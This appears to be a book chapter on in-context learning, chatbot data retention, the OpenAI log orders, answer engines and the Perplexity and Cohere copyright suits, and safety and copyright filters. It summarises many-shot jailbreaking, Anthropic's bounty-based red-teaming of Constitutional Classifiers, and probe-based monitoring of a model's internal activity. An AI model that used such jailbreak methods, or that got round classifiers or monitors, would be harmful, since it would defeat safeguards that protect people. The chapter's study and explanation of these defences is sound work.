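GPT-3's context window could hold about 20 examples of 100 tokens each, while the K2-Horizon flagship's window of about 512,000 tokens can hold about 5,000. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), by Agarwal, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with hundreds or thousands of examples and found large gains on many tasks. With enough examples, the model could also override some of what it had learned in pretraining, such as by using labels correctly when their usual meanings were reversed.

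Long prompts can also undo safety training. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues filled prompts with invented conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. The more of these conversations a prompt contained, the more likely the model was to comply with a real harmful request. Extra post-training raised the number of examples needed, but a long enough prompt still worked.

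A developer with hundreds of examples could fine-tune a model on them instead of putting them in the prompt. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, using up to 2,000 examples and LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs less compute. Prompting usually did better with small datasets, but fine-tuning sometimes did better with larger ones. Much of the benefit of a long prompt seemed to come from examples that resembled the question, which suggests that the model wasn't working out one general rule from all of them.

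A model can also use the same fact differently depending on whether the fact is in its prompt or was learned through fine-tuning, as Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Suppose the only information about two invented pumps is the sentence "The Torvex replaced the Brill". A model can easily say what replaced the Brill if that sentence is in its prompt, but often can't if it was fine-tuned on the sentence, because it was trained on the fact in only one direction. Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers had a model spell out such inferences from its prompt and added them to the training data.

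Fine-tuning is cheaper than putting examples in the prompt when a task recurs. A thousand examples of 100 tokens add 100,000 tokens to every prompt, so 10,000 questions would require a billion tokens of input. Fine-tuning processes those 100,000 tokens once per pass over the data. Providers can save part of the prompt's computation for reuse, which reduces the difference in cost. A prompt is still easier to update for a rule that changes every week.

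### Memories of users

In-context learning normally ends with the conversation, but chatbots can now carry information into later conversations. Usually, software saves notes about a user or searches old chats, then places the relevant text in a new prompt. If in March the mechanic mentions working on dialysis pumps, a saved note about it can affect an answer in June.

Such a note is easier to correct than a fact in the weights, because the user can delete it. But it can outlast the chat it came from, and a wrong or outdated one may affect many answers before anybody notices. OpenAI says that temporary chats in ChatGPT create no memories and aren't used for training while they remain temporary.

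### What happens to a prompt afterwards

People type things into chatbots that they would never publish. The mechanic might paste in a customer's service log, or pages of a manual that the firm shows only to its technicians. This may break a confidentiality agreement and weaken the firm's claim that the manual is a trade secret. Pasting can also copy copyrighted text. A lawsuit over one page is unlikely, but a company that put Westlaw's headnotes into the prompts of a competing search tool could face some of the arguments that succeeded against Ross, even if it didn't train a model.

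The provider's terms then determine whether the text is also used for training. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on personal users' conversations unless those users opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. By default, it doesn't train on inputs or outputs from its business products or its API, the service through which other software uses its models. Anthropic has asked personal users to choose whether to allow training on their chats. If they agree, it can keep the data for five years, though the choice covers only new or resumed chats, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*.

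| Service | Training on conversations | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Deleted chats go within 30 days, with legal and security exceptions |
| OpenAI API | Not by default | Generally 30 days in logs, or none under a zero-retention agreement |
| Claude, personal | If the user allows it | Up to five years if allowed for training; deleted chats leave back-end storage within 30 days |

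The storage periods come from OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days for safety work, on every platform that offers the models. A business that wants no storage therefore has to check the terms for the model as well as the service.

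The account holder controls these settings but may not own the text. If the mechanic uses a personal account and hasn't opted out, the firm's manual could become training data without the firm's consent. Deleting the chat later wouldn't undo that training.

### The OpenAI log orders

A court can override a provider's deletion rules. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered personal ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan and most API customers, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with zero-retention agreements, whose data OpenAI never stored.

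OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the news publishers had named. If a mechanic in Ohio deleted a chat containing the manual in June 2025, OpenAI may therefore have kept a copy in its legal archive long after the usual 30 days.

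In a separate dispute over handing over logs, the publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. After the publishers accepted, OpenAI proposed to search that sample and produce only the conversations that involved their works, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

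OpenAI's objection, *Memorandum of Law* (2025), argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations were unrelated to the claims of infringing outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that were related. The court answered that unrelated conversations also matter to fair use. They can show what people use ChatGPT for and how often its answers might replace a newspaper article. A sample OpenAI selected by keyword couldn't show how rare such answers are.

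Stein considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order enough to safeguard privacy. He also distinguished the users from people whose phones had been tapped, because they had "voluntarily submitted their communications", as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports. They did, but few can have expected their messages to become evidence in someone else's lawsuit. Removing names doesn't always hide a person or a company, either. A message about the only dialysis pump in a small town may identify the clinic without naming it.

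OpenAI says it has complied with the order, but the publishers dispute how it did so. In a motion of 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, replaced millions of the logs they had requested, and blacked out so much text that the sample was unusable. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT reproduced their articles on a substantial scale. Wang told both sides to propose a schedule for further arguments, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). Wang does not appear to have ruled on the allegations yet.

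## Perplexity and the publishers: answering from retrieved web pages

Much of the text in a chatbot's prompt now comes from sources other than the user and developer, such as web pages. When somebody asks about recent news, software searches the web, adds passages from the pages it finds to the prompt, and has the model answer from them. Perplexity, a company founded in 2022, built its main product this way and calls it an "answer engine". Several publishers have sued Perplexity, saying that it copies their articles and leaves readers with no reason to visit their sites.

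### From a question to a cited answer

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes two ways an answer engine can get web pages. Some systems copy pages into their own database in advance, while others fetch text from a search engine or website when a user asks a question. Both methods involve copying, and a chat service may keep the fetched text in the conversation's history.

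A program then splits each page into passages, since most of a long page may be irrelevant to the question. The researchers who introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual name for this method, split Wikipedia into 100-word passages. Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The model also turns the question into a vector.

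Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no tidy meaning. Suppose ours have three, which roughly stand for pressure, faults and sales. The mechanic asks "Why has the outlet pressure dropped?", and the question's vector q is (2, 1, 0). A common measure of how well a passage's vector p matches it is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃) / (length of q × length of p)

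The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so q has a length of √5.

| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum outlet pressure is 6 bar | (2, 0, 0) | 4 / (√5 × 2) | 0.89 |
| A blocked strainer starves the pump of water | (1, 2, 0) | 4 / (√5 × √5) | 0.80 |
| High-pressure pumps are 20 per cent off | (1, 0, 2) | 2 / (√5 × √5) | 0.40 |

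The passage about the strainer answers the question but ranks second, behind one on the same subject that doesn't answer it. The model can still give the right answer if the software passes on the top two passages, but with only the first, it has to guess or rely on its weights. Many systems therefore use another model to read the top passages alongside the question and reorder them.

Finally, the software numbers the chosen passages and adds them to the prompt with an instruction to cite them. The model uses them as it would any other text in its prompt. It also generates the citation numbers, which the software turns into links. Unless the developer adds a separate check, nothing ensures that a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it.

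### How much retrieval helps, and where it fails

Retrieval can greatly improve answers to short factual questions. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search scored 90 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of such questions, compared with 38 per cent for GPT-4o alone. The test suits search engines because each question has one undisputed answer that is usually on the web.

Retrieved passages that don't contain the answer can make a model's answers worse. *Sufficient Context* (2025), by Joren, Zhang and colleagues, separated cases where the retrieved text was enough to answer the question from cases where it wasn't. Google's Gemma model gave wrong answers 10.2 per cent of the time with no retrieved text and 66.1 per cent with insufficient text. The extra text made the model less likely to say it didn't know.

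Citations are another weak point. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether cited sources supported the answers LLMs gave to medical questions. About 30 per cent of the individual statements GPT-4o made with web search were unsupported by the sources it cited, and nearly half its answers contained at least one such statement. A reader who sees a link after every sentence could easily trust these answers too much.

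News publishers also care whether the link leads to them. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Together, the tools got more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37 per cent. Few people use a search tool this way, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary answer is wrong.

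*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, came closer to ordinary use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent. Broadcasters have a stake in this result, though their journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant misreports their stories.

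Sometimes the retrieved page contradicts what the model learned in training. The model has to follow the page in some of these cases for retrieval to be useful, but if it always did, it would repeat other people's mistakes. For *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave six models documents in which they had altered facts. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's false one more than 60 per cent of the time, but less often when the false value was wildly implausible. A model might therefore reject a web page that lists a bolt's torque as 400 newton metres instead of 40, but it would probably accept one that lists 45.

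All these tests used models that are now old, so current error rates may be quite different. The kinds of error are likely to last longer, because each comes from a separate step in the process.

### What the publishers allege

According to Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* allege in their suits that Perplexity copies articles when it builds its search index, using its own crawlers and other companies' databases, and again when its answers reproduce them word for word or nearly so. Neither claim depends on a model having trained on the articles.

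| Plaintiffs | Suit filed | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones and the *New York Post* | October 2024 | Survived a motion to dismiss; evidence gathered |
| Encyclopædia Britannica and Merriam-Webster | September 2025 | Motion to dismiss some claims filed; evidence due by March 2027 |
| Reddit | October 2025 | Mostly survived motions to dismiss |
| *The New York Times* and *Chicago Tribune* | December 2025 | Motion to dismiss some claims filed |
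| CNN | 2026 | Motion to dismiss some claims filed |

The publishers' commercial complaint is that Perplexity's answers replace visits to their sites. Perplexity used to advertise that users could "skip the click" and dropped the line after Dow Jones sued, according to a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*. Bloomberg Law's *Britannica, Merriam-Webster Sue Perplexity AI Over Scraping* (2025) reports Britannica's claim that Perplexity is "cannibalizing traffic" that Britannica needs to sell subscriptions.

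The best-known measurement of this effect is a Pew Research Center study of how 900 American adults used Google in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent for pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits. Google may show summaries mainly for questions that need fewer clicks anyway, so the summaries probably don't account for the whole difference.

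CNN's suit involves more than 17,000 stories, videos, images and other works. The law firm Knobbe Martens' *How CNN's Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against Perplexity AI* explains that Perplexity had negotiated a term sheet for a licence with CNN before the talks failed, and suggests that this could hurt a fair use defence. The failed talks alone shouldn't decide whether the use was fair, because the US Supreme Court has said that asking for permission and being refused doesn't count against fair use. But the talks are evidence that CNN could have sold this kind of access.

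### Who presses the button

In its motion against the *Times* and *Tribune*, Perplexity contests the claim about its answers and leaves the claim about building the index for later. In American law, a direct infringer is someone whose own deliberate act causes the copying. Perplexity relies on a 2008 decision about Cablevision, a cable company whose customers recorded programmes on its central servers. The appeals court held that the customer made each recording, even though Cablevision had built the system and chosen the channels. Perplexity argues that its users likewise cause any copying in the answers, because its software responds automatically to their questions.

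The company also says the newspapers got their examples with unusual prompts, such as requests for an article's first five paragraphs. By its count, they showed a matching answer for only eleven of the *Tribune*'s 3,245 copyright registrations. It denies responsibility for any infringement by users, citing *Cox v. Sony*, a March 2026 Supreme Court decision. Under that ruling, a company is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement.

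The newspapers replied in May that Perplexity can't blame users for the outputs of a system it built, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

The Cablevision comparison fits the newspapers' examples fairly well, because someone who names an article and asks for its contents resembles a viewer who picks a programme to record. It fits an ordinary question much less well. If a user asks why a bridge collapsed, Perplexity's software selects whose article to retrieve and the model determines how much of it to repeat. The defence is therefore strongest against the publishers' clearest examples of copying. Even if it succeeds, the claim about the index remains, because no user asked Perplexity to build the index.

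### The rulings so far

No court appears to have decided yet whether Perplexity's copying of articles is fair use. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the Dow Jones case or move it to California. The ruling mostly concerned whether New York was a proper place to sue.

The later orders in the case are about evidence. In March 2026 the court refused to make Perplexity hand over documents on how it measures and improves its product, according to Law360's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. In April it ordered Perplexity to produce seven more months of user logs, according to Moreno's *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs* (2026). In July Failla gave the publishers access to two founders' personal emails because the founders had used those accounts for company business, according to MLex's *Dow Jones, NYP Holdings win access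 to Perplexity AI founders' personal emails* (2026). The logs may prove the most useful of these, since they can show what people ask and whether they open the sources. The court's schedule gave expert witnesses until 19 October 2026, so a ruling on fair use could come next.

Reddit's case is about how Perplexity obtained the text. Reddit says that SerpApi, a scraping company, took Reddit users' posts from Google's search results and that Perplexity bought them. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a judge found it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to bypass access controls. Judge Loretta Preska does not appear to have ruled on the motion in the *Times* and *Tribune* cases.

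### Advance Local v. Cohere

The closest decision on the answers themselves involves Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses. Fourteen publishers, including *The Atlantic*, *The Guardian* and Condé Nast, sued it in February 2025. They say its Command models, when connected to retrieval, output whole articles, long excerpts and "substitutive summaries". When retrieval is off and a user asks for a particular article, Command often invents one and puts the publisher's name on it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). This contrast makes it fairly clear that the real articles came from retrieval, not the model's weights.

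Cohere asked the court to dismiss several claims, including the one about summaries. It argued that the summaries put facts into new sentences. Judge Colleen McMahon refused on 13 November 2025. She found that the publishers had adequately alleged that the outputs were too similar to their articles, and one output had copied eight of ten paragraphs from a *New Yorker* article. The publishers' trade body, the News/Media Alliance, notes in *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss* that Cohere had not challenged the claims about crawling for retrieval or about word-for-word copies. Cohere can still win, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

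Seven months earlier, Judge Stein had dismissed a similar claim in the OpenAI litigation, brought by the Center for Investigative Reporting over summaries of its articles. He found that the summaries, written in bullet points and short paragraphs, differed from the articles in style, length and sentence structure. He later let novelists pursue their claim over summaries that reused settings, plots and characters.

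These rulings can be reconciled because copyright can protect a novel's plot, which the author invented, but not the events in a news story. A summary can therefore infringe a novel's copyright without using any of its sentences, but a news publisher has to show that the summary follows the article's wording or arrangement.

### Is retrieval transformative?

The U.S. Copyright Office considers retrieval less likely than training to be transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose. Training on a large and varied corpus turns millions of works into a model that can do many unrelated things, such as correcting grammar. Retrieval selects a particular work because it is relevant to the user's question, then uses it to write the answer. If the answer is a shortened version of a news article, it serves much the same purpose as the article. The Office contrasts this with supplying a link,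 and cites earlier cases in which courts ruled against companies that sold abstracts or excerpts of news stories.

The law professor Diab (2026) makes the strongest reply in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*. He argues that courts should look at the whole tool instead of one summary. An answer engine can compare many sources, find a detail buried in one of them, and explain it more simply or answer follow-up questions. A collection of abstracts can do none of this. He likens the answer engine to the video recorder, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1984 because it had substantial lawful uses, even though people could also use it to infringe copyright. In his view, answer engines compete in a new market for assisted searching, which publishers have no right to control.

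This is a good argument for letting answer engines exist. It is a less convincing defence of a particular answer that repeats most of an article, since being able to ask a follow-up question doesn't make that answer less of a substitute for the article. The video recorder case also dealt mainly with a manufacturer's liability for what customers did at home, whereas Perplexity itself runs the service and supplies the text.

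Diab accepts that much depends on evidence. If users mostly stop at the first answer and it closely follows one article, he thinks fair use would be hard to defend. If they usually continue the conversation, or the answers draw on facts from many places, he thinks the fair use defence is much stronger. He also thinks Perplexity has weakened its defence by promoting its product as a substitute for visiting the sources.

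### Refusing a crawler

A publisher that doesn't want to wait for the courts can try to keep crawlers off its site. The traditional tool is robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages, but crawlers can ignore it.

Some companies use different crawlers for different purposes. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot to build its search index, and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages in response to a user's request. A newspaper can therefore opt out of training and still be linked in answers. Google has offered less choice. Publishers have brought antitrust suits alleging that, to appear in Google's search results at all, they must let Google use their pages in AI Overviews, the summaries above those results.

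Perplexity also separates PerplexityBot, which builds its index, from Perplexity-User, which fetches pages during a conversation. It says Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt because a person has asked for the page. This argument has some merit, since web browsers don't consult robots.txt either. But an answer engine takes the text without the advertisements and subscription offers that a browser would show.

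In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, accused Perplexity of going further by disguising an undeclared crawler as an ordinary browser. Cloudflare said the crawler was making three to six million requests a day. Cloudflare had set up new sites that barred all crawlers, asked Perplexity about them, and received details of their contents. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misidentified the traffic and misunderstood how assistants work for users.

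Figures on how often bots ignore publishers' opt-outs come mostly from companies that sell protection against bots and benefit if publishers are worried. In their survey of generative AI and copyright, Cooper and colleagues cite TollBit, among others, when they say that retrieval bots increasingly ignore opt-outs. TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3 per cent at the end of 2024 to about 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Cloudflare said in December 2025 that it had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots since July, but that total doesn't show how many requests got through.

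Ignoring robots.txt has limited legal consequences in the United States. According to Sookman, Judge Stein ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that ignoring the file does not breach the federal ban on circumventing technical protections. The file contains rules for bots but does not enforce them. The Reddit ruling suggests that an AI company takes a greater legal risk when it gets past a working barrier. Publishers therefore have both a legal and a practical reason to block bots on their servers. In Europe, developers who sign the code of practice for the AI Act commit to following robots.txt.

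Blocking also fails if another company supplies the text, so a publisher could block every Perplexity crawler and still find its articles in answers that use that company's results. In November 2026 *The New York Times* and three other newspapers sued Brave, a browser company that also sells search results to AI developers. In a test by the *Times*, Brave's service returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words in one story, according to *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026).

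### Paying for live access

Because a site's server can refuse requests, its owner can charge for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing "pay per crawl", in which the owner sets a price and a crawler gets a page only if its operator agrees to pay. If the pump firm charges one cent per page and answer engines fetch its repair pages 20,000 times a year, it earns $200. That isn't much, but the firm knows that each payment is for one page fetch.

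Large publishers usually negotiate licences instead. Tobitt lists a deal worth up to $50 million a year for Meta to use News Corp's content in its AI products, and reports that OpenAI's agreements with two Indian newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. Perplexity announced a $42.5 million fund in August 2025 to pay publishers whose work its products use. These prices don't reliably measure the value of live access, because such deals may also cover training or settle a legal dispute. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha*, for example, ended its suit against OpenAI by signing an agreement.

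Payment by use is practical here because a retrieval system can record every page it fetches and every passage it puts into a prompt. A developer can't say which of the millions of works in a pretraining corpus produced a given sentence, so it has no obvious way to divide the money. But retrieval records show only that a passage was in the prompt, and the model may have answered from its weights instead.

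A document is also far easier to remove from an answer engine's index than from a trained model. Once the engine deletes its index entry for the pump firm's manual and any saved copies, its next answer can't draw on them, though it could still find the manual on a dealer's website.

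## Constitutional Classifiers and copyright filters: checking inputs and outputs

Removing a dangerous skill or a memorized song from a trained model is harder than dropping a page from an answer engine's index, but a developer can check the model's inputs and outputs. An input filter checks the prompt before the model processes it. An output filter checks the answer on its way to the user and can cut it off. Both are separate software, so they leave the model's weights unchanged, and a company can update them without retraining the model. Corpus filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*, happens much earlier and keeps text out of the training data.

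Filters work in four main ways. The table shows how each might keep the pump manual out of a chatbot's answers.

| Method | Data it needs | What it would block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Words or phrases | Answers containing the manual's title | Blocks a review of the manual |
| Matching | The protected text, or fingerprints of it | Answers that share a long run of characters with the manual | Misses a paraphrase |
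| Trained classifier | Many labelled examples | Answers that look as if they came from the manual | Blocks some original answers on the same subject |
| Monitor of internal activity | Labelled examples and access to the model's internal activity | The same answers, judged from numbers the model computes while writing | Needs new training for each model |

### From written rules to a trained filter

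Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes trained filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training such a filter requires many labelled examples, and real ones are rare. OpenAI paid workers in Kenya to label violent and sexual text for an earlier filter, whereas Anthropic had models write most of the examples.

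The process starts with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The team then builds the training data in four steps:

1. A model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes requests covering both lists, along with harmless and harmful answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
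2. Software translates, paraphrases and otherwise varies these examples.
3. A model writes imitation attacks based on known types.
4. The team adds harmless prompts and answers that it collected from outside contractors, not from Claude's users.

Finally, the team fine-tunes smaller Claude models on this data to act as filters. The allowed list matters as much as the forbidden one, because a filter trained only on forbidden chemistry could learn to flag all chemistry. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new examples, but a badly worded rule can produce thousands of badly labelled ones.

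Chatbots show answers while they are still generating them, so the output filter can't wait for the end. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Its training loss is

loss = λ × (next-token loss) − [log q(1) + log q(2) + … + log q(T)]

where q(t) is the probability that the filter gives the correct label after t tokens, T is the number of tokens, and λ sets the weight of the ordinary language-model loss. Suppose a harmful answer gets scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 after its first three tokens. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.51 and 0.11, so the filter loses most for its low first score. If the threshold is 0.8, the software stops the answer at the third token.

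### What the first filters stopped and what they cost

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for it to be usable as a product.

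For the next version, the team expanded the allowed list, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model. They tested it on 5,681 automated attacks of kinds they had kept out of the training data. Claude blocked 95 per cent of the attacks with the filters and 14 per cent without them. The filters raised the refusal rate in 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed by 23.7 per cent.

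Training classifiers on the synthetic examples seems to have been worthwhile. Sharma and colleagues also prompted a larger Claude model to do the filtering, and one version of the prompt included 32 of the training examples. All the prompted versions stopped fewer attacks, refused more ordinary conversations and cost more to run than the trained classifiers.

The attacks in the test all concerned ten questions about chemical weapons, so 95 per cent isn't the share of harmful requests that the filters would stop in real use. The 0.38-point rise in refusals represents only 19 conversations, and refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so the filters affect chemists more than the average user. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also mentions that somebody found a universal jailbreak during a bug bounty programme.

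### A monitor inside the model

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. It judges each answer together with its question, because "heat it gently, then stir in the second powder" could come from a cake recipe or from instructions for making something dangerous. Using a large filter to do this for every conversation raised the cost by half, so the team added a cheaper first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the large filter.

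In the final version, the first stage is a probe, the kind of simple classifier that Laubrock used to study Olmo 3. It computes

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where the a's are numbers from Claude's internal activity at a given token, and training sets the w's and b. A high z means the exchange is probably harmful. Claude has already computed the a's in order to answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion.

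When the probe's score is high enough, the larger filter computes its own z, and the software combines the two:

final z = 0.55 × (probe's z) + 0.45 × (larger filter's z)

Suppose any score above 0 counts as suspicious. A student's question about acids gets 1 from the probe, so it goes to the second stage, where the larger filter gives it −3. The final score is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.8, which is below 0, so the student gets an answer. Combining the two classifiers works well partly because they tend to make different mistakes.

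The table compares four systems. One attack exposed a serious weakness by getting fairly detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for question and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
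| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less computation. Anthropic says it would add about 1 per cent to the computation Claude Opus 4 uses. There is less evidence that it is also the most secure, because one weakness found in 198,000 attempts is hard to distinguish from two in 226,000. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it.

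Anthropic says its new system cut false refusals by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The 0.38 per cent was published in 2025 and came from a different test. In the newer study, the older design refused 0.073 per cent, so the fall from that figure is about a third. The 0.05 per cent counts every refusal in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, so some may have been correct.

### Forty thousand false alarms

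Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of the rest, rates close to those of the 2025 filters.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 40,000 |
| Let through | 5 | about 9,960,000 |
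| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

Only about one flag in 420 is correct. The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. If f falls to 0.05 per cent, there are about 5,000 false alarms, and one flag in 54 is correct.

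A false alarm that only blocks an answer is a nuisance, but if the company closed accounts or called the police because of a single flag, it would nearly always act against an innocent person. Having people check 40,000 flagged conversations first, at two minutes each, would take more than 1,300 hours. The two-stage design does this checking by machine. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, which would be 550,000 of these 10 million requests, and the larger filter cleared nearly all of them.

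The filter also misses five harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues argue that these misses do less damage than they seem to, because making a weapon takes many steps and a non-expert would need reliable help with most of them. If a process has ten steps and somebody has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the person can't try again or find a missing step in a library, so it shows why partial protection helps but not how much.

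Requests for copyrighted text are probably far more common than requests for weapons. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were for song lyrics, a filter with the same error rates would catch 9,500 of them and wrongly flag about 40,000 others, so roughly one flag in five would be correct.

### Copilot's check for public code

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, has a filter that compares text directly. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company introduced an option in June 2022 to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Users can now choose to see matching suggestions instead, with links to the repositories that contain the code and any licence GitHub detects. This is useful because a match isn't necessarily an infringement, since many open-source licences allow copying as long as the programmer keeps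 a notice.

GitHub says that Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it with an index of all public repositories on its site. Typically, less than 1 per cent of suggestions match. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. If the pump firm publishes its controller software on its own website, the filter won't detect it.

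It also won't detect code that does the same thing in slightly different characters. The lines "flow = volume / seconds * 60" and "rate = v / s * 60" perform the same calculation, but once spaces are removed, the longest run they share is "s*60". A long program with new variable names might share no run of 150 characters with the original, even if its entire structure was copied.

Prose has the same problem. Suppose a filter stores a fingerprint, a short number computed from the text, for every run of eight words in the pump manual. The sentence "Close the inlet valve and drain the pump before removing the cover" has twelve words and therefore five such runs. Replacing "drain" with "empty" changes all five, so the filter finds no match. With runs of four words, five of the nine fingerprints would still match, but the filter would also flag many unrelated manuals.

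A classifier or an embedding model could compare meanings instead. It would catch the paraphrase, but it would also catch an original description of the same procedure, which copyright allows. Matching is even worse at detecting style, because a new song in a famous songwriter's style may not share a single line with that writer's work. Copyright generally doesn't protect style, so a filter that blocked it would give songwriters more protection than the law does.

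### Reference copies and private prompts

A copyright filter needs the text it protects. This is easy for GitHub, which already hosts the repositories. A chatbot company that wants to block passages from novels has to obtain the novels, and even if it stores only fingerprints, it needs the full text long enough to compute them. Copyright owners could supply the text, but the pump firm would then have to find every chatbot company, send each one its manual and trust them all to keep it safe. Large publishers could do this much more easily.

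Making a reference copy for a filter without permission may well be fair use in the United States. In 2009 a federal appeals court allowed the plagiarism checker Turnitin to store students' essays because it used them to detect copying rather than as essays to be read. A filter's copy has a similar purpose, but that defence wouldn't automatically cover training a model on the same file.

Input filters raise privacy concerns because they process every prompt, including the mechanic's service log with customers' names. A program that checks a prompt and keeps nothing intrudes very little. But companies often keep records to investigate misuse or improve the filter, and employees or a court may then read them.

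Flagged conversations are also useful training data. Anthropic didn't need to train its first filters on customers' chats because it had the contractors' examples, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to train on conversations flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of other training.

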